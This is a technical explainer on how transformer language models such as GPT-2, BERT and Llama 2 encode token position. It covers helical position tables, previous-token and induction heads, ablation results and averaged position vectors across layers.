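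Overall, the distances in BERT's table had a correlation of only 0.168 with the Hellinger distances, so word statistics accounted for less than 3% of their variation. This is weak support for the conjecture, although the test may be unfair because BERT learned its table mainly from other text. The study did not test GPT-2, and a helix doesn't fit the conjecture well anyway, since one full turn brings distant positions closer together again.

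### Why the curve bends

Layer normalisation gives a better reason for the table to curl. It rescales each hidden state, so a layer's output depends mainly on the vector's direction, not its length. A straight line of any length spans less than 180° when seen from the origin. If GPT-2's position vectors lay on a line, adding a given word's embedding to each of the 1,024 vectors would also produce points on a line, and neighbouring positions would differ by less than 0.18° on average. Making the line longer would not help, because the angles between the extra positions would shrink towards its ends.

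A curve that bends can wind around the origin as often as necessary, so neighbouring positions stay distinguishable without any vector becoming long. A single circle is enough for a short text, but with more positions, either the points crowd together or later laps repeat earlier points, so the curve has to spread into more directions.

Gibson and Kamoda et al. both measured nearly constant lengths, which fits this account because a straight line cannot keep a constant distance from the origin. But the models they measured were already trained. Training the same model without layer normalisation would directly test whether the table straightens out. The account also doesn't explain why the curve turns at a regular rate, since an irregular path over the same sphere would keep positions just as far apart.

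### Why it turns regularly

Regular turning makes sense if attention heads need to find tokens by offset. A head that attends three tokens back must use the same QK matrix at positions 10 and 900. This is easiest if each step along the text changes the position vector in the same way. If that change preserves distances, repeating it can trace only a straight line, circles, or circles combined with a steady drift, as in a helix. A head couldn't pick out the token three places back if positions lay on a straight line, but it can on circles by using rotation, as in the sinusoidal code.

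A steady drift would eventually make the vectors longer, which seems to conflict with their constant length. Lu and Guo suggest that a helix's axis may be a short piece of a very slow circle, which would resolve the conflict. Two circles of fixed size, one fast and one slow, keep the vector's length constant and still look like a helix over a limited range.

There is some direct evidence that models use learned waves in this way. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) traced how some attention heads in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, come to concentrate on nearby tokens. RoBERTa's learned position table contains sinusoid-like waves, which pass into the queries and keys, and the heads shift the waves' phases relative to each other. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's table also produces a wave-like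 term in the first layer's attention scores, and a second term that rises steadily with position.

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, come closest to an experiment on why the waves are there. They trained small six-layer models to fill in missing words. One model added an ordinary learned position table to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does. Another kept a learned position vector of 48 numbers separate from the 720 numbers for content. Its attention heads also got a learned bonus or penalty for each range of offsets, so it did not need its table to work out how far apart two tokens were.

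Its table collapsed almost completely into two dimensions, which held 94.1% of the variance, compared with 23.4% for the top two components of the ordinary table. The curve was also very slow, as waves that complete at most one and a half cycles over the whole table made up over 98% of the strength of each component, compared with less than 0.2% in the ordinary table.

The fast waves largely disappeared when the heads had another source of offsets, as we would expect if the waves exist mainly to provide them. But the two models also differ in how many numbers are available for position, and the second predicts words from the content numbers alone, so its position vectors are less constrained. A better test would use a model that differed from the ordinary one only in the extra offset information. The ordinary model's table also shows that learned tables are not always as compact as GPT-2's,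 where three dimensions hold most of the variance.

Sinha and colleagues found that models with learned absolute positions do noticeably worse on sentences that start at a later position. If heads relied only on perfect rotations, this shift would leave the purely positional part of every attention score unchanged, so either the rotation must be imperfect or the models must also use absolute position. In GPT-2, the irregular start of the helix and its outlying first point are consistent with both explanations.

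The variety among other models is harder to explain. Luo and Love also examined OPT and Galactica, two model families with learned tables. OPT's 350-million-parameter model has waves like GPT-2's, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones they examined do not. Of the three Galactica models they examined, the two smaller ones are periodic, while in the 6.7-billion-parameter model similarity comes closer to a simple decline with distance. All of these models have to find tokens by offset, so strong oscillation cannot be the only way to do it. Luo and Love suggest that GPT-2's exaggerated waves might be an artefact of training.

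The training text also affects the pattern. Luo and Love studied models with GPT-2 small's design that were trained on neuroscience articles, and found that similarity declined weakly over about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then returned to zero. The CodeParrot models, which are based on GPT-2 but were trained on Python code, have patterns that differ from each other and from those of similarly sized GPT-2 models.

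## How attention heads in GPT-2 read, copy and depend on position

GPT-2's attention heads mostly have to find tokens by their offset from the current one. In the simplest case, a previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one, which helps a model recognise phrases, join up words that span several tokens, and copy text.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label the heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 4.11 is the last head in the fifth layer. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other offset. Most of these heads are imprecise. Head 4.11 is by far the sharpest, and its second most attended offset gets about 1% as much attention as the previous token.

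### One token back by rotation

As with the sinusoidal code, a head could in principle find the previous token by rotating one position code onto another. Suppose position lies on a circle of radius 1 and advances by 36° per token, so that a full turn takes ten tokens. For the token at position 7, the head would work as follows:

1. The hidden state at position 7 contains the point at 252° on the circle, and the one at position 6 contains the point at 216°.
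2. The query matrix picks out the circle and turns the current token's point back by one step, from 252° to 216°.
3. The key matrix picks out the same circle at every token and leaves the points where they are.
4. The inner product of the query with each key is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for position 6, 0.81 for positions 5 and 7, and lower for positions 1 to 4.

At position 8, the same matrices rotate 288° back to 252°, the code for position 7. In the comments on Yedidia's *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), one reader suggested that the table is a helix because a helix lets a fixed rotation work at every position.

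### Why a slow circle separates neighbours poorly

In this example, the previous token's score leads its neighbours' by 1 − cos 36°, or about 0.19. GPT-2's helix turns much more slowly. If a full turn takes 500 tokens, each step is only 0.72°, and the lead shrinks to 1 − cos 0.72°, or about 0.00008. For small angles, the lead is proportional to the square of the angle, so turning ten times more slowly makes the lead about a hundred times smaller.

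Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the ratio between two weights depends on the difference between their scores. To give the previous token twice the weight of its neighbours, a head must score it about 0.69 higher. This would require multiplying the scores by about 3.6 on the fast circle and by almost 9,000 on the slow one. The factor needed on the slow circle would also magnify any trace of content in the position directions, which could easily drown out the position signal.

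A small component with a short period, outside the helix's three main directions, could solve this problem. Suppose 90% of each position vector's squared length lay on a circle with a period of 500 tokens, and 10% on a circle with a period of 10. The 500-token circle would contribute about 0.00007 to the lead and the 10-token circle about 0.019, roughly 270 times as much.

GPT-2 small does not depend much on fine detail in its table of position vectors. Averaging the vectors in groups of ten gives all ten positions in a group the same vector. It also erases any circle with a period of 10, because ten evenly spaced points on the circle average to zero. Yet the model's output hardly changes. When a prompt asks it to repeat "apple orange" or "orange apple", it still puts the right word first with more than 99% confidence. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

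The clearest previous-token heads (2.2, 3.3 and 4.11) also keep nearly the same attention patterns. Heads 0.4 and 0.7 appear to be exceptions. They are in the first layer, so the table is their only source of position.

### How GPT-2's previous-token heads work

The missing detail apparently comes from the causal mask. Some early heads attend almost evenly to all the tokens so far. Each new token adds one more item to the average, so the head's output can change at every step, even where ten tokens in a row share a position vector.

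These outputs help build a new position code in the hidden state. The code is visible when the input is one word repeated 1,024 times, because the tokens then differ only in position. At the input to the third layer, the hidden states form a helix in nearly the same three directions as the helix in the position embedding table, but the two curves do not coincide.

Head 2.2 depends on this new code. Averaging the code in groups of ten just before the head does great damage to its attention pattern. But the head doesn't rotate the current token's code onto the previous one. Its query points along the helix in the direction of travel, at a tangent to the curve, and it finds the previous token in three steps:

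1. Near the current token, scores rise with position, because later points lie further along the tangent.
2. The causal mask removes all later tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest score.
3. The head lowers the score of any token whose content matches the current token's. The current token always matches itself, so the previous token now has the highest score.

The third step also explains why the head typically has trouble finding a word that occurs twice in a row. The previous token matches too, so the head lowers the word's score.

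A query tangent to the position curve at the target token separates neighbouring tokens better than a query that matches the target's position code. On a circle where the code advances by an angle θ per token, moving one token away from the target changes the score by sin θ for the tangent query and by 1 − cos θ for the matching query.

| Tokens per turn | Angle per token | Difference with a matching query | Difference with a tangent query |
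|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36° | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 7.2° | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.72° | 0.00008 | 0.013 |

With a period of 500 tokens, the tangent's signal is about 160 times as strong. But the tangent works only because the causal mask hides later tokens, which would otherwise score even higher. RoBERTa has no causal mask, and Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found that its heads shift the phases of its position waves. Rotation may therefore describe RoBERTa's heads better than it describes GPT-2's.

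Head 4.11 raises the previous token's score instead of lowering the current token's. Averaging the position code in groups of ten just before this head does little harm. But the head's attention pattern changes if every fifth token is unable to attend to its predecessor in the first four layers, even with the position table intact. Head 4.11 therefore seems to combine what less precise heads, such as 2.2 and 3.3, have written about each token's predecessor.

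### From the previous token to copying

Previous-token heads matter for copying because they label each token with the one before it. Suppose a text contains "ninja turtle" and later "ninja" again. An induction head in a later layer can then predict "turtle" by attending to the token labeled "ninja" and copying it.

Changing the labels can change the prediction. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". Altering head 4.11's attention so that "pirate" received the label "ninja", and doubling the head's output, made "pirate" the most likely word at 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction barely changed, probably because other heads still supplied the correct label.

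Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found similar redundancy by comparing the directions each head writes in with the directions later heads use. Head 4.11 had a stronger connection to the keys of each of GPT-2 small's five main induction heads than any other head that could feed them. But when Wang replaced its output with a constant average, the model lost only 1.9% of its copying ability.

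### Relative patterns from absolute codes

Alex Gibson's *Positional kernels of attention heads* (2025) describes a wider pattern that includes previous-token heads. It treats each key in GPT-2 as a content vector plus a position vector, so the attention score is the sum of a content term and a position term. The exponential of the score is then the product of a content factor and a position factor. The position factors give the attention pattern that the head would have if every token had the same content.

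These attention patterns come in three main types. Some heads attend to roughly the last five tokens, in others attention fades slowly with distance, and others spread it almost evenly. When Gibson moved the query along the text, the local patterns moved with it and kept their shape. The heads therefore attend by relative position, although the position embedding table supplies only absolute position.

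Heads can also combine position and content. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. The position patterns of 0.1 and 0.10 favour nearby copies, while 0.5 attends to near and distant copies almost equally. The method is most reliable in the first layer, because later hidden states may also track things such as the number of the current sentence, which makes position harder to separate from content.

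Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, tested how closely GPT-2 follows this kind of shift symmetry. The inner product of two position vectors in GPT-2 small depends almost entirely on the offset between them. In 7 of the 144 heads, the average attention pattern also depends mostly on offset. Replacing these heads with fixed patterns that give each offset a constant weight raised perplexity by 2.5%. One borderline head caused most of that increase, and replacing only the other six raised perplexity by 0.3%.

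This test shows that the heads' average behaviour is relative, but not that they all use position codes. The seven heads include 4.11, but also 0.1 and 0.5, which attend to matching tokens. Every token matches itself, so such a head often attends to the current token, at offset zero, whether or not it uses position.

### Measuring the distance between two copies

Finding the token at a known offset is easier than measuring an unknown offset, which GPT-2 seems to do when a word recurs. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* traces one route for this, from head 0.5 to neuron 1168 in the feed-forward part of the first layer.

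Suppose a word occurs at positions 200 and 500. At the second occurrence, head 0.5 gives about half its attention to each, so it copies the average of their two position vectors. Its effect on neuron 1168 falls almost linearly along the text. Let P(n) be the effect of attending to position n alone. The head then contributes

(P(200) + P(500)) / 2 = P(500) + (P(200) − P(500)) / 2

The last term is positive and grows with the distance between the copies. The first term depends on where the word is, so without a correction, an unrepeated word at position 100 could activate the neuron more than the repeated word at position 500. The other heads in the layer mostly attend to recent tokens, so their effects depend on the current position. Those effects and the table's direct effect together nearly cancel P(500).

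The remainder is mainly a measure of distance. An average distance of 100 tokens raises the neuron's input by about 1.0. The neuron tends to activate on words that recur after a gap, such as a key term that appears once per paragraph, but not on very common words, whose copies are too close together. The analysis relies on several approximations and does not show that later layers use the neuron.

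A nearly linear signal suits this neuron, but position as a whole lies on a curve. Gibson (2025), in *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, describes a more general method, based on a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use for repeated tokens. The idea is that a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. If f(i) and f(j) are the codes of two nearby positions, then

f(i) − f(j) ≈ (i − j) v

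where v is the change in the code per token on that stretch. One attention head can supply f(i) and another −f(j), and the size of their sum in the direction of v gives the distance.

A single fixed measurement doesn't work along the whole curve because v changes. On a circle, v points in opposite directions on opposite sides, so a measurement that gives the right distance on one side would give its negative on the other. Gibson solves this by placing "sentry" points at regular intervals along the curve and giving each one a pair of neurons. Both neurons respond only when the current position is near their sentry, and the pair uses the value of v for that stretch.

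For example, the sentry might raise both neurons to 5, while the distance signal adds 0.3 to one and subtracts 0.3 from the other. The activations are then 5.3 and 4.7, and their difference, 0.6, is proportional to the distance. If unrelated content raises both by 1, the difference is still 0.6. Twisted-pair cables work the same way. Their two wires carry opposite signals, so taking the difference cancels interference common to both. Only one pair of neurons is active at a time, so adding up the differences from all the pairs gives the distance anywhere on the curve.

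In this simplified model, noise can cause errors where the active sentry changes. If the curve passes close to itself, sentries far apart along it will respond together. A longer curve also needs more neurons. The construction shows that a transformer can measure short distances on a bent curve with ordinary heads and neurons, but it does not test how much GPT-2 depends on this method.

### A second position code

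GPT-2 small's early layers can use other position codes besides the position table. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found five heads (1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7) that write absolute position into the hidden state again, in new directions.

They found the five heads by predicting each head's average output from token identities alone and looking for heads that departed from the prediction. To see what these heads add, they took each head's output at many occurrences of the same word and subtracted the average output for that word. A linear probe could predict the current token's position from the remainder with an R² of about 0.67. When they shuffled the positions, R² fell to about zero.

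A linear function of the current position's table vector accounts for 61–67% of the variation in the five heads' outputs, compared with at most 4% for head 2.1. This sets the five heads apart in a way the probe result alone doesn't, because position is also easy to decode from some other heads, such as head 2.1 (R² = 0.56).

The heads could have been writing an offset that happens to be correlated with absolute position, so Adler and colleagues also checked where each head attends:

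- Head 1.2 usually attends one token back. A code for the offset would hardly change along the text, but the head's output changes steadily with absolute position.
- Head 1.10 attends to tokens up to 161 places back, so an offset code would have plenty of room to vary. Offsets explain 26% of the variation in its output and the table vector explains 66%. Adding offsets to the table vector explains nothing more.
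- Heads 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7 attend mainly to a marker at the start of the text. The offset from this marker is the absolute position, so the test cannot tell the two apart.

In the last three heads, the marker contributes the same value vector wherever the current token is, but its share of attention changes because the query contains the current token's position. The share falls as the text goes on in heads 1.3 and 1.8, and rises in 2.7. For 1.3, the table vector predicts the share almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The head thus turns position into the strength of a fixed vector, while the rest of its attention, spread over nearby tokens, adds further variation.

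All five heads write most of their position signal in new directions rather than simply amplifying the code from the table. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the table's variance over the positions tested (8 to 191), but only 0.2–18.8% of each head's position signal lies in those directions. The new signals are 0.97 to 1.90 times the size of the original code. Each is again a curve, with one coordinate that changes steadily along the text and another that traces an arc.

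This result can hold even though the helix at the third layer in the repeated-word experiment lies in nearly the same three directions as the table's. That helix comes from the whole hidden state, which still contains the original table vector, and it covers all 1,024 positions. The table's code may vary so much over that range that it dominates the leading directions.

Adler and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the second code. They found a 20-dimensional subspace that holds 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined position signal. They removed it from those heads' outputs and left the table's code in place. The loss on the next token rose by 0.0117 nats, so the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about 1.2%. As a control, they removed the same subspace from layer-1 heads that do not write position there, which raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats,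 about 38 times less. Removing a random 20-dimensional subspace from the five heads raised it by 0.0011 nats, about 11 times less.

Both controls probably removed much less signal than the main test did, so the ratios partly reflect how much signal was removed. Even so, the result shows that the table's code cannot fully replace the second one. Removing the second code changed attention patterns mostly in the third layer, so heads probably use it there. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats) and for the first tokens of words (0.016). It hardly changed for punctuation and fell slightly for later tokens of words.

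Adler and colleagues suggest two reasons why a second position code is useful, though they tested neither. It is cleaner, because these heads write almost nothing but position, while the table's code shares its directions with some content. Attention can also stretch or compress the scale, for example to separate early positions more sharply. The same search found no early group of position heads in Gemma 2 2B, where rotary encoding keeps absolute position out of the values.

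### Deleting the largest position directions

Wang tested how much copying depends on the directions in which position varies most. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures how well the model copies. Wang then deleted a two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state before every layer and the final prediction, and measured how much of that drop disappeared.

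For the GPT-2 models, the subspace was spanned by the first two principal components of the position table. The Pythia models use rotary encoding and have no such table, so Wang averaged their middle-layer hidden states at each position over 32 random sequences and took the first two principal components of those averages. To check for general damage, Wang also measured how much the loss on ordinary text rose, in nats.

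| Model | Copying lost, top two position directions | Rise in text loss | Copying lost, random directions | Copying lost, Wang's chosen directions | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 31.3% | 0.4 | 0.2% | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.3% | 0.1 | 1.3% | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.0% | 0.0 | 0.1% | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 32.1% | 4.2 | 3.0% | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 87.9% | 6.5 | 0.2% | 85.9% | 9.7 |
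| Pythia-6.9B | 68.1% | 9.3 | 0.2% | 89.5% | 8.6 |

In GPT-2 small, copying depends somewhat on the two largest position directions. The effect is fairly specific to copying, since the model's predictions on ordinary text depend little on these directions. In GPT-2 medium and large, copying hardly depends on them.

The figure of 87.9% for Pythia-2.8B is much less informative. A rise of 6.5 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token in ordinary text falls by a factor of about 665, and a model that damaged would fail at almost anything, including copying. One possible reason for the damage is that Wang's averages include the first token, whose hidden state in many models is very different from the others. The largest "position" direction might then mainly separate the first token from the rest, and deleting it could disrupt every head that uses that token as an attention sink.

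Wang's own pair of directions comes from the weights. Wang found the ten directions that the model's heads, embeddings and output matrix use most, then chose the two with the most position information relative to token information. Deleting these two destroyed 82–96% of copying in all six models. In GPT-2 large, copying almost stopped while text loss rose by 1.3 nats. That increase is still substantial, so the pair is not purely a copying mechanism. In the Pythia models, the damage is as severe as before.

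The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most important to a head. Variance measures only how far the position vectors spread out, while the head's output also depends on how strongly its matrices amplify each direction. A slow circle can account for most of the variance but barely show which of two neighbouring tokens came first, even when a much smaller component separates them clearly.

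The table's code also matters mainly near the start of the network. According to Wang's comparison of weights, heads in the second and third layers are tuned to the table's directions more than chance would predict, and almost all other heads are tuned to them less than chance would predict. By the time the induction heads act, from the sixth layer on, previous-token heads have turned position into labels such as "the token before this one was 'ninja'". These labels can lie in entirely different directions from the table's.

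Finally, the test deletes only two directions, but GPT-2's helix occupies three, and the early heads write position into others. The small effects in GPT-2 medium and large therefore show that copying can work without the two largest directions, but not that it can work without position.

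## Average position vectors in the deeper layers of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2

The hidden states in GPT-2 small's middle layers combine the code from the position table with codes added by attention heads and information about content. BLOOM and Llama 2 have no position table, yet their hidden states also change systematically along the text. Song and Zhong's averaging method allows a layer-by-layer comparison of how all these models represent position.

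### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

The method starts with many texts of equal length and their hidden states at one layer. If h(c, t) is the hidden state at position t of text c, then

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position vector pos(t) is the mean at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context vector ctx(c) is the mean over all positions of text c, minus μ. The residual resid(c, t) is what is left after subtracting the other three parts.

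For example, suppose there are two texts with three tokens each, and each hidden state is a single number:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 9 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Text B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean at position | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The overall mean is 9, so the position parts are −3, 0 and 3, and the context parts are 3 for text A and −3 for text B. At position 3 of text A, the mean, position part and context part add up to 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. The hidden state is 16, so the remainder is 1. In a real model, the same arithmetic applies to each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in the hidden state vector.

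This calculation is a two-way analysis of variance. It produces a position part for any table of numbers, so the size and shape of that part matter, not the fact that it exists. The remainder contains most of what the model has computed about the particular word at that position.

The averages also capture only what texts have in common. If the hidden state shifted in one direction with position in half the texts and in the opposite direction in the other half, the position part would be zero, even though the hidden states in each text encoded position.

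### What the four model families share

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using 6,400 sequences from several corpora. In all four families, the position vectors form a smooth curve, often a spiral, that persists through the layers. The curve's estimated rank, roughly the number of directions it spans once noise is ignored, is about 9 to 13, while the hidden states have at least 768 dimensions.

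The context vectors instead form clusters, and texts on the same topic tend to fall in the same cluster. They are also nearly at right angles to the position vectors, so the separation between position and content in GPT-2's input extends to deeper layers and other models. The near-right angles are partly expected, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04.

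The families differ most in how large the position vectors are relative to the hidden states, after subtracting the overall mean from both. The ratio is about 0.8 in GPT-2 and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the corpus. It makes sense that position is more prominent in GPT-2, which adds it to every token before the first layer.

### Outliers in Llama 2

The low figures for Llama 2 may partly reflect a few extreme tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B has a few very large values in its hidden states, in two fixed dimensions. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In one example, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

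These numbers hardly depend on the text. Replacing them with their averages left the model's performance unchanged, but setting them to zero destroyed it. They therefore act as a constant that the model relies on, and attention heads attend strongly to the tokens that carry them. Newer rotary models also have an extreme first token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B is about 14 times as long as a typical one.

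Leaving out the first token, a common precaution, would not remove the problem from Llama 2 7B. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that the first full stop keeps its huge values even when the text begins with a special start marker. The position of this full stop varies from text to text, so it affects the averages at many positions.

By a rough calculation, this effect could be large. In Sun and colleagues' example, the weaker of the two extreme tokens had values of 802 and 477, which make a vector of length 933. If 3% of texts had such a token at position 20, the average there would move by 28. By comparison, an ordinary hidden state would have a length of 13 if all 4,096 of its numbers had the median size.

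This would explain why a single direction accounts for nearly all the squared length of Llama 2's position vectors, and why their relative size hardly changes between layers, since the huge values stay almost constant from layer 2 to layer 30. If so, the strongest "position" direction mostly tracks how likely each position is to hold the first full stop or line break, and the curve that tracks position more generally lies in the weaker directions. No one seems to have tested this by recomputing the averages without the extreme tokens.

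### GPT-2 and LLaMA layer by layer

Ning and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling every hidden state to length 1 before averaging. They used 128 passages from old books for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B. They call their GPT-2 model the large version but describe it as having 12 layers, the number in GPT-2 small.

Plotting the averages for each layer of GPT-2 separately showed the waves of the position table in every layer. The curves moved steadily through the space from one layer to the next as each layer added its update. LLaMA's averages progressed similarly, but their pattern across positions was less clear.

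A plot of LLaMA's middle layers alone was more informative. In most pairs of the first six principal components, the earliest positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. Pairs of the weaker components showed only a cloud. GPT-2, by contrast, had shown a clear curve in every pair.

Ning and colleagues could not tell whether rotary encoding causes the tail. They suggest it could also arise because attention averages over more tokens as the text goes on. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the third token changes the average by up to a third, but the thousandth by at most a thousandth. The early positions would then be far apart and the later ones crowded together.

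The cloud may also be partly sampling noise. Averaging over 64 texts reduces the random variation between them to about 12%. If LLaMA's position vectors are as small as Llama 2's, at 7–21% of the hidden states, the noise is about as large as the signal. PCA could still find the strongest position directions, because the noise spreads over many dimensions, but it would miss the weaker ones. With Song and Zhong's 6,400 texts, the noise falls to about 1%. The pictures are compatible with a smooth curve of about ten dimensions in LLaMA, but they show only the first part of it.

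The same study found that, across the middle layers of both models, attention and feed-forward layers write into largely separate regions of the space. This result concerns the type of layer, not position.

### Why a smooth curve needs few dimensions

Song and Zhong also prove a theorem that connects two of their findings, that the curves are smooth and that they occupy few dimensions. It concerns the similarity matrix G, whose entry G(s, t) is the inner product of pos(s) and pos(t) for positions s and t. G is smooth if neighbouring entries are almost equal and the differences between them also change gradually.

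According to the theorem, a smooth matrix can be approximated with a few slow waves:

G ≈ F B Fᵀ

For a text of T tokens, F has T rows and k columns. Row s contains the values

1, cos(πx), cos(2πx), …, cos((k − 1)πx)

where x = (s − ½)/T runs from 0 to 1 along the text. B is a k × k matrix of weights. The error is at most a constant times D/kᵐ, where D measures the largest m-th-order differences in G. With second-order differences (m = 2), doubling the number of waves cuts this bound to a quarter. A smoother matrix has a smaller D, so it needs fewer waves.

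If the approximation is good, each position vector is close to a weighted sum of the same k waves, and the curve lies close to a subspace of at most k dimensions. For example, with coordinates cos(πx) and cos(2πx), the curve starts at (1, 1), passes through (0, −1) in the middle of the text and ends at (−1, 1). This is an arch like the one Lu and Guo saw in their translation model. Adding cos(3πx) as a third coordinate twists the arch out of its plane, and further waves add more turns.

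The shape depends on the weights in B, so the theorem does not predict which of these shapes a model will have. A straight line is also smooth, for example, and the first wave alone comes close to it. The theorem assumes that the set of position vectors is smooth and explains why such a set has few dimensions and slow waves, but not why it forms a spiral.

### Why training might produce smoothness

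A possible reason comes from research on words. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrences, must therefore place the months on a closed curve made of sine and cosine waves. Years, which don't repeat, lie on an open curve with ripples. The predicted curves match those in large language models well.

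Their theory also predicts the size of each wave. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the n-th wave around the year has an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls, on a scale where half the year is 1. With σ = 1, the second wave is 52% as large as the first, and the third is 35% as large. Slow waves dominate, as they do in position vectors.

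Even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle, because many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also vary with the season.

However, positions are not words, so we can't count how often "position 5" appears with "position 6" in a text. The nearest equivalent is that the distance between words matters more than their absolute positions in ordinary prose, which would favor a model that treats all parts of the text alike. But someone would still have to show that training turns this symmetry into smooth position vectors. Cirrincione's attempt to derive BERT's table from word statistics had little success.

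### Splitting the attention score

With average position vectors, the four-way split of attention scores that Gu and colleagues used for sinusoidal codes works at every layer, even in models that have no position code at the input. If we combine ctx and resid into a single content part c, and W is the head's QK matrix, the terms for a query at position s and a key at position t are:

pos(s)ᵀ W pos(t) + pos(s)ᵀ W c(t) + c(s)ᵀ W pos(t) + c(s)ᵀ W c(t)

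The overall mean μ adds a few more terms, some of which favour certain keys regardless of the query, while the rest do not affect the weights.

Even when position and content are at right angles, the two mixed terms vanish only if W also keeps the two subspaces apart, because W can rotate one onto the other. When these terms vanish, position and content contribute to the score independently, and training can adjust one without disturbing the other. Song and Zhong see this independence as a benefit of the near-orthogonality.

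Induction heads illustrate the split. Suppose "ninja turtle" appears early in a text, with "turtle" at position 12, and "ninja" appears again at position 60. To predict "turtle", the head must attend 48 places back. The distance will be different in another text, so the position–position term can't identify the right token. It might even favour the previous token, giving 1 to position 59 and −1 to position 12. But if the content–content term gives 5 to position 12 and 0 to position 59, the totals are 4 and 1, and position 12 gets about 20 times as much weight as position 59. In Song and Zhong's analysis, the content–content term does account for the matching.

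"Content" here includes information that the model used position to compute. The induction head finds "turtle" by a label that a previous-token head wrote using position. Because the label depends on the word, it averages out of pos(t) and counts as content. A large content–content term therefore doesn't mean that the model could have done the task without position.

Urrutia also found this difference between early and late layers using another method, which rearranges the tokens and checks whether a head's attention follows them or stays at the same positions. In a rotary model, attention in early heads mostly stayed at the same positions, while attention in late heads was more likely to follow the tokens.

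### Removing and replacing the position vectors

Song and Zhong describe the position vectors but don't test the effect of removing them. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, using the same averaging method. They split the value vectors, which attention heads copy between tokens, into parts and deleted different parts in every layer after the first. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

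| Model | Nothing removed | First tokens: whole value | First tokens: μ + pos | First tokens: pos only | Positions 32–256: pos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | 17.20 | over 1,000 | 6.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | 37.92 | over 1,000 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 217.13 | 7.98 |

Removing the position part, pos, from the values of the first few tokens makes performance collapse, and Dong and colleagues conclude that later tokens rely on it. But removing those tokens' entire values, including pos, does far less damage. This is likely because the first tokens are attention sinks, which heads weight heavily. Deleting only pos leaves the average value μ in place, so the heads add a large amount of μ to every other token. The collapse may therefore come more from the added μ than from the loss of position. Deleting pos at positions 32 to 256 has almost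 no effect, so the models don't seem to need the position curve in the values there.

Attention heads could still use position information from the hidden states in their queries and keys. Removing position vectors from the queries and keys of a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters sharply reduced attention to the first tokens. It also made attention fade less with distance, so this fading comes partly from position information in the hidden states, even in a rotary model.

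Replacing a model's position vectors gives the clearest evidence that the model uses them. Dong and colleagues trained a version of the same model without any position encoding, on texts of 2,048 tokens. On books, its perplexity was 11.9 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. They then replaced the position vectors in the fourth layer's output with a stretched copy of the curve, so that a token near position 4,000 received roughly the vector for position 2,000, scaled up by 10%. They left the first four tokens unchanged. Perplexity fell to 15.6 at 4,096 tokens but rose slightly, to 13.5, at the original length.

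The weights and the words were the same as before, so the unfamiliar position vectors must have caused most of the failure. But the stretched curve has the same bends as the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bends matter.

### Random tokens and addition

The smooth curve persisted when Song and Zhong used sequences of random tokens, which lack regularities such as typical opening words. The trained weights must therefore produce the curve, at least in large part, whatever the input.

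Transformers do not always learn smooth position vectors. Song and Zhong also trained a small transformer with a learned position table on addition problems written out character by character. Its position vectors had abrupt breaks, and its similarity matrix was far from smooth. The model added numbers of the lengths it had seen in training but failed on shorter ones. Song and Zhong suggest that the lack of smoothness may prevent it from generalising.

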